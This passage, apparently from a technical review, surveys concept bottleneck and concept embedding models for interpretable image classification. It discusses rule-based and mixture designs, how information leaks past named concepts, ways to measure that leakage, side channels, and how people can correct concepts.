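Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the single number for each concept with a vector, a list of m numbers. For each concept, the network computes from the image a vector v⁺ for its presence, a vector v⁻ for its absence, and the probability p that it is present. It passes on the mixture

p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

and a linear classifier predicts the class from the mixtures of all the concepts. If a person corrects a concept, p becomes 1 or 0 and the model switches to the matching vector. During training, the team replaced each predicted p with the correct answer a quarter of the time, so that the classifier would learn to respond to corrections.

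The vectors differ from one photograph to the next, even for the same concept. As a result, the model generates case-specific weights, although Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do not describe it that way. If wᵢ is the part of the linear classifier that applies to concept i, the score of a class, leaving out the classifier's own constant, is

s(u) = Σᵢ wᵢ·vᵢ⁻(u) + Σᵢ pᵢ(u) [wᵢ·(vᵢ⁺(u) − vᵢ⁻(u))]

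The first sum is a constant that the network generates for this image, and the expression in square brackets is the weight it generates for concept i. No stability penalty or dictionary restricts either.

This freedom explains the gains in accuracy. In the artificial XOR task, the class is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. Fixed linear weights cannot represent this pattern, but weights that change from case to case can. In the Dot task, each of two concepts records whether an arrow points the same way as its own reference arrow, and the class records whether the two arrows point the same way as each other. The concepts alone do not determine the class. Concept embedding models still beat bottlenecks with one number per concept by up to 45 percentage points, so much of their accuracy must come from information in the vectors beyond whether each concept is present.

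On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the team used only six concepts for 256 classes. The concept embedding model was about 5 points more accurate than a network without concepts. Corrections also worked well, and much better than in a hybrid model that simply added unnamed numbers to the bottleneck.

Using a vector for each concept instead of a single number makes the last step impossible to read. In a version of the bird task with 28 concepts and m = 16, the classifier receives 448 numbers instead of 28. For 200 species it needs 89,600 weights, none of which applies to a named quantity. The probabilities p still show which concepts the model detected, but not how they led to the species. The vectors also allow more leakage.

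### Writing a rule for each case

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, tried to keep the accuracy of the vectors while making the last step readable again. Their deep concept reasoner uses the vectors only to build a logical rule, then evaluates that rule on the ordinary concept values, which lie between 0 and 1.

Two small networks produce the rule for each class, and both take a concept's vector as input. The first computes the concept's relevance, which is near 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and near 0 if it doesn't. The second computes the concept's role, which is near 1 if the rule requires the concept to be present and near 0 if it requires the concept to be absent. The rule joins the conditions for all relevant concepts with "and".

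Given the birdwatcher's photograph, the networks might generate the rule "red on the wing and not yellow head" for the red-winged blackbird.

| Concept | Predicted value | Relevance | Role | Truth of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the wing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Yellow head | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Black back | 0.9 | 0 | either | 1, so it has no effect |

In the version of fuzzy logic that Barbiero and colleagues use, "and" takes the smallest value among the conditions, so the rule is true to degree 0.2. Correcting "red on the wing" to 1 raises this to 0.4, and then setting "yellow head" to 0 raises it to 1. After the first correction alone, changing the value for wing colour again would make no difference unless it fell below 0.4. If a correction also changes the concept's vector, as it does in a concept embedding model, the networks may produce a different rule,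 which the birdwatcher would then have to read.

To keep rules short, the model compares each concept's relevance score with the average over all concepts, and users can adjust a setting to get longer or shorter rules. They can also use a rule to look for a counterexample by reversing concepts in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant, until the prediction changes.

Barbiero and colleagues report improvements of up to 25 per cent over earlier interpretable concept models, and rules that matched the known ones in some tasks. But one of the tasks on which their model did better was Dot, where the concepts don't determine the class, so the choice of rule has to supply the missing information. For example, when only the first concept is present, the networks can produce the rule "first concept" to get a yes or "second concept" to get a no. Although both rules are easy to read, neither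 is the reason for the answer.

*CLMN: Concept based Language Models via Neural Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) presents a text model that uses the same pair of networks. Its assessment of rules is more pessimistic, with a warning that a classifier based on them alone would perform badly because it would not make full use of the vectors.

### Choosing from a list that people can check

The deep concept reasoner can generate a new rule for every photograph. Barbiero and colleagues summarise its behaviour by collecting the rules it generates on the training data, but a new photograph may produce a rule outside that collection. With 112 concepts, each required, forbidden or ignored, there are about 10⁵³ possible rules. Checking them all would be pointless even if it were feasible, because any combination of concepts satisfies some possible rules and violates others.

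Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, solved this problem with a fixed rulebook. Training produces a small number of rules, and a selector network reads the image and chooses one of them. The model then evaluates the chosen rule on the predicted concepts. Suppose that the rulebook for the red-winged blackbird contains two rules:

- Rule A: red on the wing
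- Rule B: red on the wing and not yellow head

| Red on the wing | Yellow head | Rule A | Rule B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | always no |
| no | yes | no | no | always no |
| yes | no | yes | yes | always yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no | depends on the selector |

You can read this table without understanding the selector. Whichever rule the selector chooses, the model will never predict a red-winged blackbird if the concept "red on the wing" is absent. For longer rulebooks, standard verification software can test, before anyone uses the model, whether a required property holds for every choice the selector could make and every combination of concepts.

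The guarantee covers only the last step and applies to the predicted concept, not the bird itself. If the concept encoder predicts red where there is none, the answer can still be wrong. The last row of the table also shows that some questions can't be answered in advance.

Debot and colleagues prove that their model can in theory be as accurate as any neural network that answers a yes-or-no question. The proof needs only three rules: one with no conditions, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. To answer yes, the selector chooses the first rule, which is always true because it has no conditions. To answer no, it chooses a rule that is false: "all present" if some concept is absent, and "all absent" otherwise. The selector therefore determines the answer regardless of which concepts are present.

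Debot and colleagues recognise that this would make the explanation worthless, so they train each rule to resemble the concept patterns of the cases it applies to. A rule for apples should look like a description of typical apples. This works only for positive cases, because a rule that correctly rejects a pear must not match it. An explanation of why something is not an apple may therefore be much less informative.

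A person can also edit the rulebook during training, by adding a rule or forbidding a concept in a rule. Debot and colleagues suggest this could remove bias. For example, a bank might forbid all rules from using an applicant's sex. But the selector still reads the raw input and could choose between the permitted rules based on sex, so the edit alone would not make the model fair.

### Mixtures of linear and symbolic formulas

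Rules that join concepts with "and" are fragile. If each of 112 bird concepts is wrong 3.4 per cent of the time, as in the independent and sequential bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues, and the errors are unrelated, the concepts in a five-concept rule are all correct 84 per cent of the time, compared with only 2 per cent for a rule that uses all 112.

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) observed this failure in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*. In their tests, the deep concept reasoner and the rulebook model did well with small sets of concepts, but their error rates were close to 100 per cent on the two tasks with more than 100 concepts. (Francesco De Santis of the Polytechnic of Turin, who led this work, is not the De Santis who extracted concepts from trained networks at MIT.)

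Their alternative keeps the selector and the fixed list but replaces the rules with formulas, or experts:

P(y | u) = Σₘ P(m | u) P(y | z, formula m)

The sum includes every formula, weighted by the probability P(m | u) that the selector assigns to it. This is a mixture of experts over predicted concepts, so if the selector splits the probability among several formulas, no single formula explains the answer.

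In the linear version, each formula is a list of weights and a constant. A model with one formula is an ordinary bottleneck model. If there are two formulas, each concept has only two possible weights for a given class. The team compared this with LICEM, an earlier model that generates new weights for every image. LICEM's weights for the concept "brown underparts" and the crested auklet, a seabird, were spread continuously around zero.

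The symbolic version also finds the form of the formula. De Santis and colleagues first train the concept encoder and the selector with small neural networks in place of the formulas. The trained selector divides the training data among the experts. An evolutionary search then looks for a short formula that fits each expert's share, using only operations the user permits. The formulas replace the small networks, and further training adjusts the numbers in the formulas.

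One task was to predict the horizontal position of a pendulum from a picture, with the angle α among the concepts. The search found the correct formula, 8 sin(α) + 10. The table gives the average error for different sets of permitted operations, and the size of the result, measured as the total number of symbols, variables and constants in the formulas.

| Permitted operations | Error | Size |
|---|---|---|
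| +, − | 3.80 | 3 |
| +, −, × | 2.12 | 19 |
| Full set, including sine | 0.46 | 6 |
| Small neural networks as experts | 0.46 | 706 |

With the sine function, the model is as accurate as one with neural experts and over a hundred times smaller. Without it, the predictions are worse, even when multiplication is allowed and the formulas are about three times as long. A user who doesn't know trigonometry can get a formula without sines, and the encoder doesn't need retraining, but in this case the formula would predict poorly. The search also recovered the known formula in two other tasks and missed it in a fourth, which involved an exponential function.

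No version was best on every task. Linear formulas gave a good balance on classification tasks with many concepts, where they were up to 65 per cent more accurate than logical rules. The symbolic version did best on numerical predictions.

In theory, enough linear formulas can approximate any continuous function of the concepts. De Santis and colleagues give a bound for formulas that each cover an equal share of the possible concept values:

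error ≤ C (b − a)² D / M^(2/n)

Here n is the number of concepts, a and b are the limits of their values, M is the number of formulas, D measures how curved the true function is, and C is a constant. Halving the bound takes 2^(n/2) times as many formulas. That is twice as many for two concepts, 32 times as many for ten, and an impractical 2^56 times as many for 112. A short list of formulas therefore works only if the true function is close to a few linear pieces.

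Extra formulas also raised accuracy when De Santis and colleagues removed some of the concepts. They count this as an advantage, but the missing information can only have come through the selector, which reads the image. The number of formulas limits how much information the selector can pass on. A single selector that picks exactly one of five formulas conveys at most log₂5, or 2.3 bits, while identifying one of 200 species takes 7.6 bits. With only two classes, or with a separate selector for every class, the choice of formula could identify the class by itself.

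De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector, the network that chooses among the formulas, is a black box. Their measure of size excludes it, so the 6 in the table covers only the formulas.

### Comparing the designs

In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) divides interpretable models into three parts. A backbone turns the input into unnamed features, a concept encoding map turns the features into concepts, and a concept composition map turns the concepts into a prediction. Concept embedding models mainly change the encoding, by representing concepts as vectors instead of numbers. The other models in this family mainly change the composition.

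The division between predicting concepts and combining them fits an ordinary bottleneck model better than it fits most of this family. Generated weights, written rules and selectors all depend on the input or on vectors computed from it, so the composition uses more than the concept values. Only the scenic model of Marcos and colleagues has a composition that depends on the attributes alone. This makes its last stage the easiest to audit, but that stage cannot adapt to anything outside the model's 102 attributes.

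The accuracy figures below come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the models. Barbiero co-authored the papers behind all the models in the table from 2022 onwards, so most of the comparisons between them come from one circle of researchers. Every model has an opaque concept encoder, and the third column lists what else is opaque.

| Model | Generated or chosen for each case | What else stays opaque | Reported accuracy |
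|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network, 2018 | a weight for each concept | the network that generates the weights; the meaning of learned concepts | 98.7–99.1% on digits, 78.6% on CIFAR-10 |
| Contextual semantic bottleneck, 2020 | the few groups that contribute most | nothing after the attributes | τ of 0.609, against 0.645 for an ordinary network |
| Concept embedding model, 2022 | a vector for each concept | the vectors and the weights on them | up to 45 points above bottlenecks with single numbers; 5 points above a network without concepts on CelebA |
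| Deep concept reasoner, 2023 | a new logical rule | the networks that write the rule | up to 25% better than earlier interpretable concept models; near-total failure above 100 concepts in the 2026 tests |
| Concept-based memory reasoner, 2024 | one rule from a fixed list | the selector | good with few concepts; near-total failure above 100 in the 2026 tests |
| Linear mixture, 2026 | probabilities for one to five linear formulas | the selector | up to 65% above logical rules |
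| Symbolic mixture, 2026 | probabilities for one to five formulas of any permitted shape | the selector | error of 0.46 on the pendulum, equal to neural experts |

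## Information that bypasses the named concepts

An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no selector or concept vectors, but information from the image can still bypass the named concepts on its way to the class, because a concept's score can carry more information than its name suggests.

Suppose that two species of bird both have red wings. Someone who knew only that a bird had red wings would have to guess which of the two species it was. But suppose the concept encoder gives "red wing" a score of 0.7 for every bird of species A and 0.9 for every bird of species B. A person reading these scores would correctly conclude that both species have red wings, but the classifier can also use a threshold of 0.8 to separate the two species perfectly.

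Researchers call this leakage. It makes the explanation misleading, because "species B, mainly because of the red wing" gives a reason that applies equally to species A. The encoder may instead have responded to the shape of the beak, which the score would not show.

### Evidence of leakage

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested concepts that could not help with the task. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct answer was always no. A second network then predicted from the encoder's two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Half the digits were odd, so the correct concept values would have allowed only 50 per cent accuracy, but the network reached 69 per cent.

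The encoder was trained without the odd and even labels, so nothing in its training rewarded encoding them. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a score depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between yes and no, and that this distance varies with the image's general appearance. The score for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images differed most. That position alone was enough to classify 86 per cent of the digits correctly as odd or even.

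Joint training also encourages leakage. Another test used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the class was "yes" if at least two were present. A jointly trained bottleneck model had labels and neurons for only two of the concepts. Those two determine the class only when they agree, so their correct values alone would give an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score containing only its own concept would have given 0.5. Adding an unnamed neuron did not solve the problem, because it did not consistently capture the missing concept and the named scores still mixed several concepts.

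Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem in the knee X-rays. They trained models that each used a single concept and compared them with a classifier that received the concept's correct value. The table gives the range of errors across the ten concepts.

| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
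| Classifier given the correct values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, any one of the ten concepts predicted the grade almost as well as all ten together, so it hardly mattered which finding the neuron was named after. Sequential training probably leaked some information too. Its error was lower than that of the classifier given correct values for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the other, and an imperfect estimate of a finding should not predict the grade better than the finding itself. Margeloiu and colleagues consider sequential training safe from such leaks because the two sets of errors are similar.

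### Measures of leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. For concept i, with score zᵢ and correct label zᵢ*, the concepts-task leakage is

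CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(zᵢ; y) − I(zᵢ*; y)] / H(y))

If the two red-winged species are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The correct label gives 0 bits about the species and the score gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

A score can also carry information about other concepts. A "red wing" score might reveal whether the head is yellow, for example. The interconcept leakage of concepts i and j is

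ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(zᵢ; zⱼ) / √(H(zᵢ)H(zⱼ)) − I(zᵢ*; zⱼ*) / √(H(zᵢ*)H(zⱼ*)))

Subtracting the second term allows for concepts that really do occur together, such as black wings and a black back.

The team averages both measures over all concepts, which can hide a serious fault. If one of 112 concepts leaks completely and the others not at all, the average CTL is below 0.01, so the values for individual concepts matter too. Information that exists only in a combination of scores can also go undetected, since two scores may each reveal nothing about the class but determine it together.

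### Why correct answers can make predictions worse

Suppose a birdwatcher looks at a bird of species A and confirms that its wing is red. The intervention raises the red-wing score from 0.7 to 1, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the model switches from the correct answer, species A, to species B, even though the birdwatcher's information was true.

Parisini and colleagues measure this damage with an intervention score. They train a separate classifier on the correct concept values, correct all of the bottleneck model's concepts, and then subtract the bottleneck model's accuracy from the separate classifier's. A score of 0 means the bottleneck model uses the correct values as well as the separate classifier does. The table compares pairs of models that look almost identical by the usual measures.

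| Artificial data | Model | Concept accuracy (%) | Class accuracy (%) | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logits, λ = 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.674 |

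Here λ is the strength of the concept loss in joint training. Both 3dshapes models predict the concepts and the class perfectly. But after someone corrects all the concepts, the model with λ = 0.01 is 67 percentage points less accurate than the classifier trained on correct values. Concept accuracy depends only on whether each score is on the right side of 0.5, so it does not measure information in the score's exact value.

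The leakage measures distinguish the two models in every pair. Across eight versions of the data sets, CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for one version of 3dshapes, and was 0.72 for birds. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, although Parisini and colleagues describe their measures as strongly predictive. They also claim that both measures systematically outperform the older oracle impurity score, which is computed by training small networks to predict one concept from another's score. CTL had a higher correlation than the older score on all eight versions, but ICL had a lower one on three.

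A good intervention score does not rule out leakage. In the red-wing example, the corrected model predicts species B for every bird and is right half the time. A classifier trained on the correct labels could not do better, so the intervention score is 0 even though the leakage is complete.

### Why models leak

The simplest cause of leakage is a weak concept loss. In the tests, leakage fell as λ, the weight on that loss, increased, but it levelled off above zero. At very high values of λ, leakage rose again on 3dshapes. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs reached 90 per cent accuracy when λ was 10 or more.

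Leakage also depends on the form of the concept score. A yes-or-no concept needs only one bit, but a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and a logit can take any real value. The lowest leakage Parisini and colleagues could achieve was higher with logits than with probabilities.

A readable last step can also encourage leakage if it is too simple for the task. In the XOR task, where the class is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present, fixed linear weights fail on the correct values, but joint training can adjust the scores until they succeed:

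| Concepts present | Scores | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1 and 0.45 | 1.45 | 1 |
| second only | 0.45 and 1 | 1.45 | 1 |
| both | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is 100 per cent, and the rule "class 1 if the sum exceeds 1.2" is always right. The weights are easy to read but misleading, because they imply that both concepts always count in favour of class 1. In experiments with linear classifiers, Parisini and colleagues detected more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the true relationship was nonlinear.

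The remaining cause of leakage is a concept list that omits something the task requires. The team removed some of the concepts from five data sets and found more leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Models trained with a weak concept loss stayed about as accurate as before because leaked information replaced the missing concepts.

### Incomplete concept sets and side channels

A concept set is complete if the raw input contains no further information about the class once the concepts are known, so that I(y; u | z*) is close to zero. Few real lists are complete, because nobody knows in advance every property that a task will need. According to Parisini and colleagues, a classifier given the correct values for 22 of the 112 bird attributes identified 83.6 per cent of the birds, compared with 100 per cent with all 112.

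Designers can add a side channel to recover the lost accuracy. In the simplest version, the encoder outputs extra numbers r(u) that have no names, and the classifier adds their contribution to that of the concepts:

score = w·z(u) + v·r(u)

With the side channel r, a reader can see that part of the score comes from outside the named concepts, which is less misleading than hiding the same information in "red wing". But the classifier can still rely mainly on r. If the named concepts contributed 0.5 to a species' score and r contributed 3, for example, the list of concepts would explain very little.

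One way to measure this reliance is to replace r(u) with its average over all images and count how many predictions change. The concepts explain nearly everything the model does if 2 per cent change, but little of it if 60 per cent do. The result is approximate because the replacement can produce combinations that never occur naturally.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes existing side-channel models as special cases of one probabilistic model. It proposes SIS regularisation, a training penalty on reliance on the side channel. It also points out that interpretability depends on the predictor too. A model that ignores its side channel is still hard to interpret if a large neural network combines the concepts. No penalty can remove the conflict between accuracy and interpretability, however. If only the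 side channel can distinguish two species, a model that stops using it will confuse them.

*Concept embedding models*, which represent each concept as a vector, contain a less visible side channel. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results in which removing up to 90 per cent of the bird concepts barely changed such a model's accuracy.

### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that banning leakage would make concept models too inaccurate to use when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga also led the work on concept embedding models, which depend on leaked information. He calls leakage benign if the unnamed part r supplies what the concepts lack, so that I(y; r | z*) ≈ I(y; u | z*), and if each concept's own contribution stays in the part of the model that an intervention changes.

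To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises mistakes in a further prediction, made with every concept set to its correct value. Training therefore favours an unnamed part that learns what the concepts leave out and a classifier that uses the corrected values. For a concept embedding model, this made training about 10 per cent slower.

The main example uses 22 bird concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers:

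| Measure | Independent bottleneck | Model with side channel and new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Birds identified (%) | 47.6 | 73.3 |
| Average concept AUC (%) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The model with the side channel also had higher accuracy when averaged over every number of corrected concepts, from none to all 22. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' linear classifiers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, almost as many as the 4.5 shared by two independent bottleneck models that differed only in their random starting values. Without the new loss, the overlap was 2.0.

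This shows that the largest weights are still on named concepts, but 500 smaller weights could easily contribute more in total than five large ones. The two models predict the concepts equally well, so most of the 25.7-point difference in accuracy presumably comes from the unnamed numbers in the side channel. Those numbers may compensate for wrongly predicted concepts as well as missing ones. If both teams kept the same 22 attributes, correct values alone would have been enough to identify over 80 per cent of the birds.

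Another experiment weakens the case for judging a model by how well it responds to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with the correct concept values for the new term. Corrections then improved the network's predictions, and the neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8 per cent. But the network had no bottleneck, and most of its computation still had no named concepts attached. Corrections can therefore improve a model's predictions even when its named concepts do not fully explain them.

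Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a clean model with missing concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either, so one might as well choose the more accurate model. That seems mistaken, because the concepts in a clean bottleneck fully determine what the classifier predicts, even though they may describe the species poorly. If the prediction is wrong, a person can trace it to a wrong concept, an unsuitable weight or a missing concept.

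The difference matters most when a person has to approve the decision. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't include. If the model stores information about spread in the tumour-grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly delete that information. Information in a side channel would survive the correction, but the doctor still couldn't check what it contributed.

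### Concept frustration

To extend the list, a developer first has to find out that something is missing. *Concept frustration*, by a team that includes Parisini, proposes a test based on contradictions between the known concepts. In its example, a traveller who believes the Earth is flat navigates by two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole, and expects one to increase whenever the other decreases. Going deeper below the surface reduces both, which makes no sense until the traveller adds depth as a third concept.

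The test represents each known concept as a direction q in a network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder supplies unnamed directions d. The similarity of two directions depends on how strongly each affects the prediction of a black-box classifier:

sim(q, d) = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq · dᵀFd)

F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over cases near the decision boundary, where p is the classifier's predicted probability and g is the gradient of its log-odds with respect to the internal activity. Directions that don't affect the prediction therefore have zero weight in F.

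Two known concepts and an unnamed direction are frustrated if the sign of sim(q₁, q₂) differs from the sign of sim(q₁, d) × sim(q₂, d). For example, the two distances might have a similarity of −0.5 to each other, and similarities of −0.6 and −0.4 to depth. The first similarity is negative but the product of the other two is +0.24, so the three are frustrated, with a strength of 0.24. Each pair of known concepts gets the strength of its most frustrating direction, or 0 if there is none. The overall score is the average over all pairs.

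In 50 simulations of a round Earth and 50 of a flat one, the score was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.0054). Ordinary geometric similarity, without F, showed no significant difference (p = 0.118). This favours the new measure but doesn't prove that ordinary similarity can never detect frustration.

*Concept frustration* derives a formula for the accuracy of the best possible concept-based classifier when the data follow a linear model with normally distributed noise. The formula separates the contributions of known concepts, unknown concepts and the relations between them, which shows where frustration affects accuracy. In tests with language and images, adding a frustrating concept to the model changed how the existing concepts related to one another.

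The list can be incomplete even when the score is zero, because a missing concept may be important without contradicting the others. The score can also detect missing concepts only if the black-box classifier is nonlinear. If the classifier's log-odds are a linear function of the internal activity, g is the same everywhere and every defined similarity is either +1 or −1. The sign of sim(q₁, q₂) then always equals the sign of the product, so the score is zero regardless of what is missing.

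### Guarantees of completeness

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, examine concepts found inside a trained network. An encoder converts the network's internal activity into concepts, and a decoder rebuilds the activity from them, as in a sparse autoencoder. The framework defines three errors, each an average (root mean square) over the data:

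- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and the rebuilt activity.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the network's original output and its output from the rebuilt activity.
- The completeness error is the smallest possible difference between the original output and any prediction made from the concepts.

Kůr and colleagues prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

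L limits how fast the output can change with the internal activity. The first inequality holds because the output from the rebuilt activity is a prediction made from the concepts, and the best such prediction is at least as accurate. The second follows from the definition of L. For instance, if the reconstruction error is 0.1 and L = 3, the concepts can reproduce the network's output with an average error of at most 0.3.

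A related result covers explanations that give each concept a share of the output. The attribution error is the difference between the network's output and the sum of these shares plus a baseline. It is at most the fidelity error plus an additivity error, which is zero if the output is a linear function of the concepts plus a constant. Otherwise, the shares may not add up to the output. Suppose the output is the product of two concepts, both equal to 1. Setting either concept to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so an explanation based on removing one concept at a time gives each a share of 1. The shares add up to 2, but the output is 1. For smooth nonlinear functions, the team bounds the additivity error using the function's curvature.

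These guarantees concern how much information the concepts preserve, not whether the concepts are readable. An encoder that copied the internal activity would have no error, but its "concepts" would be the original unnamed numbers. Leakage can even improve completeness. The scores of 0.7 and 0.9 for "red wing" preserve the information the network needs to separate the two species, and answering "yes" for both would lose it, even though both answers are correct.

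### Concepts inferred from their surroundings

A high score for "red wing" might mean that the encoder detected red feathers, or that it recognised the species, or a marsh where red-winged birds are common, and inferred the wing. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Raman and colleagues covered the part of an image containing a concept. The models still predicted values for the hidden concept.

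An encoder always outputs some number, so giving a score when the wing is hidden is not in itself a fault. A sensible score would then be close to the share of all birds that have red wings. A score that stays near 0.9 means the encoder is relying on the rest of the picture.

Margeloiu and colleagues found signs of this in the bird models by mapping which pixels affected each concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They caution that such maps may be unsuitable for bottleneck models. But the result is plausible, because the concept labels describe species rather than individual photographs, so a model can predict a concept from any part of the bird that identifies the species.

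Inferring a concept from context is often reasonable and can make the concept prediction more accurate. But if the encoder inferred a red wing from the species, it is circular to say that the model identified the species by its red wing. The inference would also fail on an unusual bird, such as one with abnormal colouring, where an independent check of the wing would be most useful.

Researchers can remove a concept from a network's internal activity instead of hiding pixels. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* to look for the smallest set of concepts that is enough to preserve a prediction, and the smallest set whose removal changes it. For some correctly classified pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction "ship". A classifier that relies on harbours may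 fail to recognise a ship on the open sea.

Removing a concept in this way can also weaken related concepts, because Canizales and colleagues represent each concept as a direction, and related concepts have similar directions. Suppose that "harbour" is (1, 0), "sea" is (0.8, 0.6) and an image's activity is (0.9, 0.5). The image's cosine similarity to "sea" is 0.99. Removing "harbour" leaves (0, 0.5), and the similarity to "sea" drops to 0.6. If the prediction changes, the weaker match to "sea" may be responsible. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that removal can alter other concepts in practice.

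### Audits of concept scores

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, combine several such checks in an audit of retinal images. The method repeatedly alters regions of an image, records how the scores for concepts such as lesions and blood vessels change, and fits a simpler model to those changes, much as LIME does for a class. It then reports five properties:

- attribution accuracy
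- fidelity of the simpler model
- faithfulness
- stability
- consistency

The audit compared concepts from MedSAM, a medical image segmentation model, with those from a model that handles images and text. MedSAM's concepts were more closely tied to the correct image regions, and the simpler model explained 85 per cent of the variation in their changes. The other model's concepts were more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some kinds of image fault. Neither set was better on every measure, so a single "trustworthiness" score would hide these differences.

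The 85 per cent figure measures how well the audit's own model fits the changes in the scores, not whether the scores are medically correct or whether a diagnosis depends on them. The simpler model is also a collection of boosted decision trees, which is harder to read than LIME's linear model.

Tests that use random alterations can also miss the effects of deliberate ones. Sinha and Zhang report attacks that slightly alter an image to remove a concept from the model's predictions, add one, or do both, without changing the predicted class. The user would then get the right answer with a false explanation, and checking only the class would not reveal the attack.

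### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding each score to yes or no removes the information contained in its exact value. With a cut-off of 0.5, the scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both become "yes", and accuracy on the two red-winged species falls from 100 to 50 per cent. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar drop on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the class. Accuracy was high with graded scores, but with yes-or-no values it was close to the 50 per cent that unrelated concepts should give.

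Restricting a classifier to the named concepts lowers its accuracy most when the concept set is incomplete. On the five reduced data sets of Parisini and colleagues, classifiers that received the correct concept values reached between 65.5 and 84.0 per cent accuracy, compared with at least 99.9 per cent when the concept lists were complete. Errors in the predicted concepts would normally lower these figures further.

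Yes-or-no values can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about an image. Twenty such concepts allow over a million combinations of answers. Parisini and colleagues consider models that use such concepts free of leakage by definition, because they compare each concept with its own label without considering whether the label is meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues identify graded scores as the main source of leakage, although Sinha and Zhang cite their paper for the claim that yes-or-no concepts leak more.

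Adding concepts reduces the need for leakage and usually raises accuracy, but the extra concepts need labels, and a longer list is harder to read. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to decide which concepts to add. If graded scores predict the class much better than yes-or-no values, an expert can look for a missing property or divide a broad concept into more useful ones.

Penalties allow a compromise between leakage and accuracy. A stronger concept loss reduces leakage, but in tests by Parisini and colleagues it also reduced class accuracy when the concept set was incomplete. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) targets leakage more directly by adding a component that predicts each concept's internal representation from the concept's label alone. Both red-winged species have the label "yes", so the component must predict the same value for both,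 perhaps 0.8. Penalising the distance from that value would pull 0.7 and 0.9 together, making the two species harder to tell apart unless another concept distinguishes them.

Parisini and colleagues recommend checking the concept list before training an encoder. The developer trains a linear classifier on the correct concept values, then more complex ones. If only the more complex classifiers succeed, a linear last step will probably cause leakage. If none succeeds, the list is incomplete. If no concepts can be added, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model.

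## What people can do with concept explanations

A concept list can be accurate and complete without being any use to the people who read it. Four tests of usefulness are easy to confuse:

- Can a person predict the model's output from the explanation?
- Does a person make better decisions with the explanation than alone, or than with the model's bare answer?
- Does a person notice when the model is wrong?
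- Do a person's own corrections to the concepts improve the result?

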